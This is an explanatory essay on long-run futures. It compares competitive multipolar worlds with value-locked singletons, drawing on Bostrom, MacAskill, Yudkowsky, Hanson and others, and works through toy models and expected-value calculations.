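# Competitive multipolar futures and value-locked singletons: which would be better?

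## The two futures and how they can be compared

In a competitive multipolar future, two or more independent powers coexist with no authority above them, and competition among them shapes what they come to value. These powers might be states, companies, human lineages or artificial intelligences. In a value-locked singleton, a single highest authority adopts a set of values and keeps it, perhaps for as long as civilization lasts. The comparison covers millions of years and includes the settlement of other stars. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about which future would be better, partly over facts, such as whether competition erodes concern for others, and partly over ethics, such as whether variety is valuable in itself.

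### One power or many

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

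Bostrom means "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine whose plans nobody could thwart. He even counts a moral code, if it is widely accepted and detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society. If such a code tells its followers to favour one another, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join once enough people accept it and can detect cheats.

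A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. Complaints about uniformity or bureaucracy therefore apply to only some singletons. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is Bostrom's main reason for wanting a good one.

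A multipolar future has no such agency, but it can also take many forms. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a range from an oligopoly of a few AIs in rough balance to a vast population of AIs that copy themselves as far as the available energy allows. Game theory suits the oligopoly, where each AI watches the others. The vast population is better studied with economics and evolutionary biology, because no single AI in it matters much.

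### Competition and the evolutionary future

Competitive selection is the process by which agents or values that gain resources and copy themselves faster become a larger share of the population. It doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If some settlers put all their resources into new colony ships while others put half into art, after enough rounds of settlement nearly everyone alive will descend from the ship-builders. Values can also change without selection. Millidge points out that the values of AIs that keep learning from one another might drift, and that almost any random drift would take them away from human values.

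Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future fits this definition if competition leaves the world persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen before it began, whether or not the outcome is bad. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen if those actors could have bargained their way to it. Competition that someone sets up on purpose, as when a state lets firms compete for customers, does not make a future evolutionary either.

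Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice. The example is good evidence that competition can lead a species to an outcome it did not choose. It is weaker evidence that the outcome is bad, since the same history eventually led to people who, as Assadi notes, are richer and live longer than nearly all their ancestors did.

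Competition could have permanent effects if it settles into an equilibrium. If technology stops advancing, the practices that are most competitive at that level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change the actors' values, so that even if they later gain the power to choose, they choose according to the changed values. Digital minds, which could easily copy and modify themselves, might evolve to enjoy work more or to fear underperforming more. In space, agents that use resources for anything besides reproducing themselves might be outcompeted by agents that use them only to reproduce.

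Assadi sees three ways out. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent powers could coordinate to the same end. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community can ignore its rivals, as the most isolated Andaman Islanders could before ships reached them. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without at least one of these, its probability has a floor:

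P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each factor a probability of one half must accept a chance of at least one in eight, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI systems first. Assadi offers no estimate and argues only that dismissing the prospect requires great confidence in at least one of the escape routes. Two of the three routes require no singleton.

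Assadi leaves open how good such a future would be. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition permanently and drastically limits what humanity could have achieved. Assadi finds the danger plausible because fitness and moral worth are different properties, and it would be strange if they matched perfectly.

### Whether values stay fixed

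Value lock-in is a state in which the values that guide a civilization stay fixed for a very long time or for good. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organization Forethought, borrows a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. After global value lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that set. This counts as lock-in even if they are still able to change their values.

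The definition applies to any number of powerful actors, so the number of powers is a separate question from whether their values are fixed. The two are easy to confuse because rivals are one of the main things that unsettle a regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the constitution of a global government could last extremely long without competing states, especially if AI helped preserve it. But a single power makes lock-in easier without guaranteeing it, and values can also become fixed when there are several powers. This gives four combinations: one power or several, with values that are either fixed or open to change.

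| | Values stay fixed | Values keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| **One highest authority** | An AI enforces one constitution indefinitely | A world government must renegotiate its charter after a set term |
| **Many independent powers** | Owners of defensible star systems design successors who share their values | Rival lineages compete, and the faster-growing ones spread their values |

MacAskill's essay describes how a singleton could keep its values fixed. A dominant power writes a constitution and builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost all human work, whose goal is to enforce that constitution. Either the AGI runs the state, or the military and police machines obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in doubtful cases. The regime stores copies of the AGI in several places and, as later systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they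 still have the same goals. However, the values could include a method for revising them, so a regime could lock in a way of inquiring and leave the conclusions open.

A singleton that keeps learning might begin as a temporary arrangement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI gains such a large lead that it becomes the world's government in practice. It favours a charter with a time limit and a binding agreement to renegotiate, because people would design a better permanent system after more thought. The satellite organization Intelsat once had such an arrangement. Even a world dictator might reflect at length or give up power, but MacAskill thinks this is less likely than reflection in an open society, since a dictator never has to answer opposing arguments.

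Values could become fixed without a single ruler if star systems prove far easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever held a system at the start could then keep it indefinitely and design successors with exactly the preferences they wanted, so neither conquest nor generational turnover would change anyone's values. But if the owners all had the same fundamental values, their world would still count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, even if their cultures were independent.

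The last combination in the table is many powers whose values evolve, as with Assadi's digital minds and space colonists. The dispute about the long-run future is mainly between this combination and the singleton with fixed values. Because the two differ both in the number of powers and in whether values change, it is easy to attribute an argument to the wrong difference. Stagnation, for instance, is an objection to fixed values and need not apply to a singleton that learns. Arms races are an objection to having many powers, even if those powers never change their values. Some people also defend arrangements between the extremes, such as many powers under a few common limits.

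### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, compares whole futures on a scale where extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering, has a value below 0.

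Values between 0 and 1 are set by comparing futures with gambles. A future has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future with value 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. The method requires a moral view that can compare any two uncertain prospects and rank them consistently, so it excludes views on which some futures are incomparable. Someone can judge a gamble better than a certain outcome without being committed to taking it, since it may be wrong to run such risks with other people's lives.

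The expected value of a prospect is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. MacAskill uses it to show why the quality of futures in which humanity survives matters so much. In his example, the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future after survival is worth 0.1 on average, so the expected value is 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. The inputs are rough, though MacAskill describes them as close to his own views.

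The score a future gets depends heavily on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, well used, make twice the value. On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, so extra resources may add less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, free and wonderfully happy, with no war and very little suffering. In their illustration, it is worth 0.0001 on a linear view, because it leaves nearly all of about 20 billion reachable galaxies unused, and 0.8 on a bounded one. A gamble with a 1% chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is worth 0.01 on either view. That makes it a hundred times better than the utopia on the linear view and 80 times worse on the bounded view.

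The same difference affects how much waste matters. If rival powers use up half of all reachable resources in a race to claim them, half of the possible value is lost on a linear view, but the loss may be slight on a bounded view.

Bounded views are harder to satisfy than they look, however. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including distant aliens, humanity's share is so small that the view is practically linear over that range. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how the view combines goods and bads. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a civilization spread over 10²² stars that devotes one part in 10²² of its resources, or a whole star system's worth, to bad things. A view that applies the limit to goods and bads separately, with equal weight, would place this civilization below 0.5. A view that subtracts the bads from the goods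 before applying the limit could place it near the top. If goods and bads are limited separately, a world of many independent powers is at risk because any one of them could greatly reduce the total value, but a singleton that locks in a mistake could repeat it at every star.

### Best cases, typical cases and their odds

The claim that singletons are better may mean that the best singleton beats the best competitive world, that a typical singleton beats a typical competitive world, or that singletons more often turn out well. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A toy model from Moorhouse and MacAskill suggests how far the best futures may differ from typical ones. It treats the value of a future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future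 at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. If real futures are anything like this, the best singleton or the best competitive world is a poor guide to what to expect. The model assumes that nobody steers the factors together, but a singleton could do so, for better or worse.

Some invented numbers make the separation clearer. Suppose one singleton in ten reaches a value of 0.9 and the rest reach 0.02, while competitive futures range from 0.05 to 0.2 and average 0.1. The best singleton is then far better than any competitive future, but the typical singleton is worse than all of them. The expected values are close, at 0.108 for singletons and 0.1 for competitive futures. If only one singleton in twenty reaches 0.9, the expected value for singletons drops to 0.064, which is clearly worse than competition.

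This calculation uses the probability that a singleton is good once it exists, which is separate from the probability that one forms. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form, and that it could be good, bad or neutral. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat these questions separately. They first ask which outcome would be safer, and tentatively favour several superintelligent AIs over one. Then they model which outcome is more likely, assuming that one AI ends up alone if it can complete an attack before its nearest rival, which starts later, completes a defence. By safety, they mean that humans survive and keep some influence, which is a narrower standard than the value of everything a future contains.

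## The case for a singleton that holds its values

Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that if competition would by default eliminate most of what people value, only a singleton could prevent it. He uses "evolution" to mean competitive selection among cultures, organizations and digital minds as well as genes.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has led from simple replicators to conscious, civilized beings, it will probably keep leading somewhere good. His first objection is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arises, it dies out before producing anyone who can wonder about its origin. Everyone who does wonder will live on one of the remaining planets and see a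 long run of success in their past. They would see the same thing if success were nearly inevitable, so they can't tell from this record alone whether success was likely or rare.

The objection covers only the history that had to happen before observers could exist, so it doesn't explain away the gains in health, wealth and knowledge of the past few centuries. Bostrom attributes those gains to an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which humans' inherited desires no longer maximize their number of descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly anyone does. Average income has risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which depends on people wanting few children and reproducing slowly.

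Digital minds could remove both limits. Uploading, a hypothetical technology, would scan a brain in fine detail and run it as software that could copy itself almost instantly. Bostrom suggests that such a population might double within days. Expanding into space would not keep up, because even at the speed of light in all directions, the rate of acquiring new resources would grow only with the square of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. A guaranteed income for every copy would soon bankrupt whoever paid it. Without some limit on reproduction, incomes would fall towards subsistence, and those who spent resources on anything besides working and copying would fall behind.

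### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

Bostrom describes two ways such competition could go wrong even as society becomes more complex and capable. In one, uploads learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload first pays a specialist module to do its arithmetic, later buys language skills, and eventually hires an executive module to run its life. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and dwindle. The result could be a society full of intricate machinery in which nobody is conscious. Most people value a corporation only for what it does for conscious beings, and such a society would have none.

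This outcome depends on how closely modules must be fitted to one another. They may need such a close fit that bundles about the size of a human mind remain the most efficient. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no good reason to be confident of it, since human minds may be the best design only for human brains. He doesn't object to silicon minds, provided they are conscious and their welfare matters.

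In the other scenario the workers stay conscious, but the fittest way of life is constant, repetitive work aimed at tiny gains in output. Friendship, art, games and love disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom (2014) returns to this case in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, and asks whether the typical worker would suffer or enjoy the work. He warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves in the job, because minds that selection had shaped for the work might feel differently about it. This future could therefore range from terrible to fairly pleasant, though it would still lack most of what now gives life meaning.

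Play and art might also survive as signals that are hard to fake. Many animals use extravagant displays this way, as a peacock does with its tail, and some human art and humour may have the same function. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, but uploads reproduce by copying. Auditors who can inspect a mind directly would make less wasteful signals possible. And some signals that are hard to fake are worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

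### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they remain conscious and do things worth doing for their own sake. Their rivals could take their resources until they die out. But eudaemonic agents could also survive without falling in number while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom calls this second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals would use matter and energy that could have supported better lives. That judgement fits a linear view of value better than a bounded one. On a bounded view, a large and secure minority of eudaemonic agents might preserve much of what matters.

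One response is to stop rivals to eudaemonic agents from ever arising. Error-correcting codes and careful checks on each copy could prevent random mutations. However, a eudaemonic agent could still turn into something else through enhancement, new ideas, new combinations of modules or ordinary growing up. Preventing all of these changes might require banning individual experiment, enhancement and social reorganization. Bostrom calls such a world "fossilized" and considers it undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up their leisure to get ahead.

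His alternative is to change which kinds of agent succeed. Laws and institutions already affect who prospers and reproduces, and a society could design them to favour eudaemonic agents. Banning outsourcing would sacrifice a lot of output, because outsourcing is often the most productive way to do a job. Taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds would keep it in use where the returns are highest. Society would not have to get rid of every other kind of agent. It might be acceptable for robots with no feelings to own property if they made the economy so much larger that eudaemonic agents ended up with more in total.

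An economist might ask why a subsidy is necessary, since people who value art and friendship can spend their own money on them. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

- More productive rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents or capture the governments that protect them, and would reach unclaimed resources in space first.
- Some eudaemonic agents, or their descendants, might lose their old preferences, and nothing guarantees an equal flow in the other direction.
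- The survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good. A million people may all want it while each leaves the cost to others.

The tax needs an authority that can tell which minds are conscious and which activities are worthwhile. If the authority misjudged either, it would subsidize the wrong minds, and competition would then multiply them.

### Why a local power could not do it

A single state could adopt such a tax, but it would grow more slowly than states that cared only about output. Bostrom argues that selection would then act on states instead of individuals. The taxing state would shrink in importance, disappear or repeal the tax. It might repeal the tax early because it foresaw the decline, so selection could have its effect long before any conquest. A singleton has no outside competitors, so selection could not act against it at a higher level for being less productive than it might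 be.

Competition might also produce a singleton through war. Bostrom imagines a general war in which advanced minds can prove, perhaps by letting others scan them, that they have permanently committed themselves to an alliance. Eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning side and enjoy its protection forever. But that alliance would itself be a singleton, which the same agents could have created without the war.

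Keeping control over interstellar distances would be difficult. Bostrom suggests giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws and to pass that desire on to its descendants. The checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could delay settlement until it had the necessary technology. But a falling probability may not be enough. If the number of colonies doubles each generation while each new colony's chance of defecting halves, the expected number of new defectors in each generation stays the same. Either the chance of defecting has to fall faster than the number of colonies grows, or loyal colonies must be able to contain the defectors.

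### How much worth could one lost value take with it?

Bostrom's scenarios describe the loss of particular things, such as consciousness or play. In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that losing even one such thing could remove almost all of the future's value. He thinks a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

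Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that have nearly every human value but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of discovery, love or friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had a lover or a friend. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last mind is possible.

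Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilization whose members looked nothing like humans and enjoyed things he could never understand. But he thinks such a civilization will exist only if someone values it and works to bring it about. He does not expect every intelligent mind to develop boredom, for example. Many would explore only long enough to find a good option and then repeat it. A mind without boredom would not notice that it was missing and correct itself, because it would judge its goals by the values it already had.

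A newer version of the idea is Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which multiplies five factors together. A very low score on any one factor ruins the total, and the effect grows with the number of factors. With 66 factors instead of five, the average total would fall from about 0.03 to about 10⁻²⁰. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* reaches a similarly tiny figure by supposing hundreds of factors. Nobody knows the right number of factors or whether they are independent, so the model shows how value could be fragile but doesn't measure how fragile it is.

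People can hit a narrow target by aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection also produced wings without anyone aiming for them, but wings help animals survive. The dispute here is over whether consciousness, love and play will continue to give a competitive advantage to those who have them.

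Fragility favours a singleton only in combination with Bostrom's claim that selection pushes all competitors in the same direction. Yudkowsky's examples involve a mind with enormous power and a slightly wrong goal, which also describes a singleton that has locked in a mistake. Many independent powers might make different mistakes, and some would keep what others had lost. Even if Bostrom is right, Yudkowsky allows that some valuable qualities might arise by luck. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value, but accepts that an alien species might evolve them independently.

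### How far the argument reaches

Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that the default course of evolution is bad, and his stated aim is to replace confidence in evolution with agnosticism. He treats what anyone should do now as a separate question, because creating a singleton could raise other risks, such as permanent global oppression. His argument therefore gives a reason to keep the option of controlling selection. Whether to build a singleton depends on how likely evolution is to go badly by default and how well a singleton would probably turn out.

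Selection may also have less time to shape colonies than the scenarios suggest. A commenter named Russell argued under Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) that settling the reachable universe might take few generations. About 73 doublings would be enough to go from one star to 10²² stars. Uploads, however, could pass through thousands of generations within one star system. And selection can begin with differences that already exist, such as some people's willingness to copy themselves.

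The claim that only a singleton could control selection is also open to question. Assadi thinks independent powers might coordinate instead, and gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, monitoring one another without any outside authority. Bostrom could reply that an agreement strong enough to last would already be a singleton in his sense. Carl Shulman made a similar point in the discussion under *Singletons Rule OK*, and Russell answered that by such a broad definition humanity already lives in a singleton. Broadening the definition makes it easier to accept that a singleton is necessary, but it also makes that conclusion less relevant to whether there should be a single ruler.

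Strong defence is a more serious exception, because it requires no common authority. But a secure community's rivals could still take everything outside its borders, so defence protects eudaemonic agents from extinction without preserving their share of the universe. Neither defence nor a singleton permanently solves the problem of competition if there are other civilizations. Assadi credits Finnveden with the observation that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

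Even if all these objections fail, it follows only that someone must control selection, not that every value must be fixed. Bostrom's singleton can allow novelty and experiment because it keeps the power to step in later. It must hold fixed only its constitution and the loyalty of its colonies. This is still a form of lock-in, since no powerful actor could come to reject the basic laws, but it leaves art, religion, science and most of morality open to change.

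Shulman gave another reason to have a singleton while people are unsure about ethics. A singleton can dissolve itself if people later decide that independence would be better, whereas nobody can recall a wave of replicators once it has left. This is a good argument for keeping control early on, but it fails if the singleton locks in a refusal to dissolve.

### Who would fix every value?

None of the main writers on this side wants to fix all of today's values. In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky calls a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", but he asks only for a few stable global properties that would prevent a wasteful race for unclaimed space, the takeover of life by agents that only replicate, and the torture of captive minds in remote star systems. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a superintelligence follow what people would want if they knew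 more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agree and leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. It would need more agreement to steer people towards a specific future than to prevent one. The proposal also explicitly allows the process to rewrite or replace itself.

Others also worry about fixing present values. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. He wants to protect the future from destruction and then let a process that allows moral growth guide it. In a passage quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill recommends a "long reflection", a period of safety lasting perhaps many centuries in which people debate what a good society would be before anything becomes permanent.

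The closest thing to a defence of full lock-in is the opinion, listed among common reactions in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that an AI should simply optimize liberal democratic values. Alongside it, the page suggests that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. Others defend partial lock-in. Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, but in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century": Lock-In* he says that locking in protections for human rights could be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could preserve detailed values and institutions for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They see an existential risk if the values are badly chosen, but they also think humane values and liberal democracy may need some such stability to survive.

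A defender of full lock-in could argue that a civilization with good values would do best to fix them exactly, as soon as it could do so reliably. If value is fragile, most changes to those values would make the future much worse. If a change removes the value that would have led people to regret it, nobody will want to reverse it. And any procedure for revising values exposes them to drift, manipulation and selection.

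The weakness of this argument is its assumption that we already know what good values are. Suppose that good values have twenty essential components and that present understanding has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently. The chance of getting all twenty right is then about 36%. The more fragile value is, the more a lock-in loses when one component is wrong, so fragility is a reason to fear early lock-in as well as drift. Locking in a short list of prohibitions, such as a ban on torture, avoids much of this problem because it requires fewer correct answers.

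Full lock-in looks better on a bounded view than on a linear one. On the bounded view, Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, so permanently fixing its values would beat any open process with a lower expected value. On the linear view, the utopia is worth only 0.0001, so an open process would be better even if it had only a one in 5,000 chance of reaching the best feasible future and otherwise ended in extinction.

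## The case for an open, competitive civilization

The oldest argument for an open, competitive civilization is that if nobody yet knows which values are good, people can try many different answers and compare the results. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Beren Millidge have added claims about what competition did for humanity in the past and what might happen if it stopped.

### Experiments, discoveries and removable rulers

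In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that imperfect people need different "experiments of living" just as they need different opinions, because only practice can show what a way of life is worth. Customs record what earlier people learned, but those people may have misread their experience, and a custom that suited them may not suit someone with a different character. Mill also thinks that people develop judgment and moral feeling only by making choices, so following even a good custom merely because it is the custom doesn't develop them. He limits the freedom to experiment to conduct that doesn't harm others.

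Friedrich Hayek makes a related argument about markets in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He observes that there would be no point in holding a race or an exam if everyone knew the result beforehand. Competition between firms is useful because it reveals facts that no planner has, such as which goods people want and how cheaply someone could make them. Hayek accepts that where competition is most useful, nobody can test how well it worked, because nobody knows the right answer to compare its results with.

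A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, so the market makes that kind of mistake visible. Ways of life are harder to judge, because they can spread even when they make people worse off, as farming did to early farmers in Assadi's example. So Hayek's argument is stronger for competition over how to achieve a goal than for competition over which goals to have.

Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), argued that we should ask how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove their government without bloodshed. He also favoured reform in small steps, because a planner who remakes a whole society at once can't tell which change had which effect and will be tempted to silence critics who report failures. By Popper's standard, a singleton could be acceptable if it held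 free elections, but not if nobody could remove or amend it, however good its founders' intentions were.

### Hanson's objections to a world government

Hanson expects humanity to try a world government, since states and firms have both grown over the centuries. He worries mainly that it would have no outside rivals. A badly run state can lose people, wealth or wars to its neighbours, but a world government could survive while doing harm. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could no longer "foot vote" by moving to a place with a better government, and might have nowhere to escape to if the world government became a tyranny.

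In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson lists three fears: a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid the settlement of space. Even a tiny yearly risk of collective suicide adds up over long periods. If a world government had a one in 10,000 chance of making a fatal decision each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 37%. If ten separate civilizations each ran the same risk, the chance that at least one would last that long would be about 99%. This assumes that they fail independently and that none destroys the others, and rivalry may make both assumptions false. A single government could also lower its own risk by requiring decades of sustained support for any drastic decision.

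Hanson used to take some comfort in the fact that large organizations tend to be inefficient, because he thought an early world government would therefore promise too much, disappoint people and collapse. But futarchy, his own proposal for better government, could remove this safeguard. In a futarchy, people choose the goals, and betting markets pick the policies that traders expect to achieve them best. Hanson warns that a world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. But he says a large regional futarchy with a long-term goal that would fail if civilization collapsed might be "just what we need to get us to the stars". So he objects mainly to a competent government with bad goals and no rivals, and much less to large-scale government as such.

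In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) also objects to the long reflection that MacAskill recommends. He argues that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life, because many small choices add up within decades to something nobody could easily undo. Preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war. If he is right, the reflection would need a powerful world government long before anyone had worked out what that government should value.

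### Descendants who choose for themselves

Hanson applies similar reasoning to future minds in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He thinks people who demand total alignment, meaning AIs that reliably want what humans want, are really asking for minds enslaved forever. He would rather treat AIs as descendants and let them adapt to their own circumstances.

Hanson defines genes unusually broadly, as whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants. By this definition, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AIs to fit into human society, so they give them tendencies towards laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass the same traits on to the new ones they help build. Hanson concludes that AIs will be humanity's descendants, and that natural selection favours creatures that support their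 descendants, even very strange ones. He compares fear of AI with a proposal to let nobody leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed. The people in space would be descendants of people on Earth, so it makes little sense to treat them as enemies before they exist.

He adds that human values were never going to stay the same. Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and he expects technology and the economy to change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. Humans born after such a change might seem as alien as the AIs that people fear today. Anyone who would accept these humans but reject the AIs needs to explain the difference.

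The appeal to natural selection is the weakest part of this argument. Selection may favour creatures that support their descendants, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do so. Hanson also counts an AI as a descendant only to the extent that it carries on human traits. If AIs lost all of these traits after many rounds of redesign, his argument would no longer apply to them. Hanson expects the traits to persist without strict control, but Yudkowsky denies that they would.

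### Weak selection between cultures

Hanson's recent work on what he calls cultural drift suggests that there may already be too little competition. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that humans owe their success to copying one another, combined with natural selection among the groups that copy. This process keeps cultures suited to their circumstances only if there are many different cultures, bad customs have serious consequences, circumstances change slowly, and customs don't change much at random. Hanson compares the process to driving, where a car going too fast on a winding road will eventually leave it if the driver reacts too slowly.

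In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson distinguishes selection within a culture from selection between cultures. One firm can try a new tool without asking anyone, so tools still improve quickly. But individuals can't easily vary the laws and moral rules that a whole society enforces. These improve only if societies differ and the less successful ones shrink or copy the others. Hanson's example is paid organ donation, which only Iran allows, so the practice can spread only if Iran does well enough to persuade other countries to copy it.

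Hanson supports this with an analogy from biology. Reefs, rainforests and rivers are divided into small habitats with many small species, and more of today's life descends from such places than from large uniform ones. This suggests that selection between species matters more than most people assume. He calls the effect substantial but gives no figure. He says industries with many small firms likewise innovate more overall than industries with a few big ones.

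By his account, the world of 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. The population doubled roughly every thousand years, and customs barely changed within a lifetime. War, famine and disease soon wiped out any culture whose customs did it serious harm. Nation-building later merged these cultures into one or two hundred national ones, and in the past century the elites of those nations have become alike. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, people admire activists who change moral norms, and cultures rarely die out.

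Hanson sees falling birth rates as the main symptom. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, which would bring innovation to a halt. Insular religious groups would then inherit the world. The Amish, for example, have been doubling every 20 years, a rate that multiplies a group about a thousandfold in two centuries. Some people don't care whether their culture is adaptive, but Hanson replies that lineages that die out can't achieve anything else either.

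A singleton with fixed values would be an extreme case of what worries him. Its values would not drift, but if they stopped working when circumstances changed, no other culture could take over. This is a good reason for a singleton to keep some ability to adapt, but a weaker reason to prefer competition, because a power with no rivals only has to survive, which is easier than outgrowing everyone else.

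Some of what Hanson calls drift may also not be a loss. He suggests that people may be reverting to the habits of hunter-gatherers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war and dominance. Many people would call most of that progress. The weak selection he regrets results from health, wealth and peace, and he admits that bringing back poverty, war and disease to strengthen it would do severe harm. Splitting the world into insular groups, another possible remedy, would slow innovation. AIs could supply the missing variety and selection less painfully, provided they were free to develop their own cultures.

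### How competition could produce kindness

Hanson's theory explains why a civilization might need competition to survive, but not why the survivors would be good. Millidge offered an explanation in a December 2025 talk in San Diego. He argues that severe competition can't always destroy what humans value, because humans evolved under it. Plankton also remain diverse, even though they compete fiercely in almost uniform water.

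The main mechanism is cooperation. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who all fight each other, so selection favours the feelings that hold groups together. Affection helps animals find and keep allies, anger punishes cheats, and envy discourages large differences in power. Play and curiosity arose instead because exploring helps an animal learn. Human cultures built on these drives with ideals that parents and teachers pass on, such as charity, duty and justice. Millidge regards liberalism as a technique that lets people with different beliefs work together, and notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. He thinks a society of AIs might invent something similar.

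A standard example from game theory shows how cooperation can benefit even selfish agents. Two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the victim gets 0. In a single meeting, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose, though, that after each meeting they meet again with probability d, and that an agent who has been cheated never cooperates with the cheater again. Steady cooperation then gives each agent an average total of 3/(1 − d). Cheating gives 5 once and 1 at every later meeting, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation therefore does at least as well as cheating if d is one half or more.

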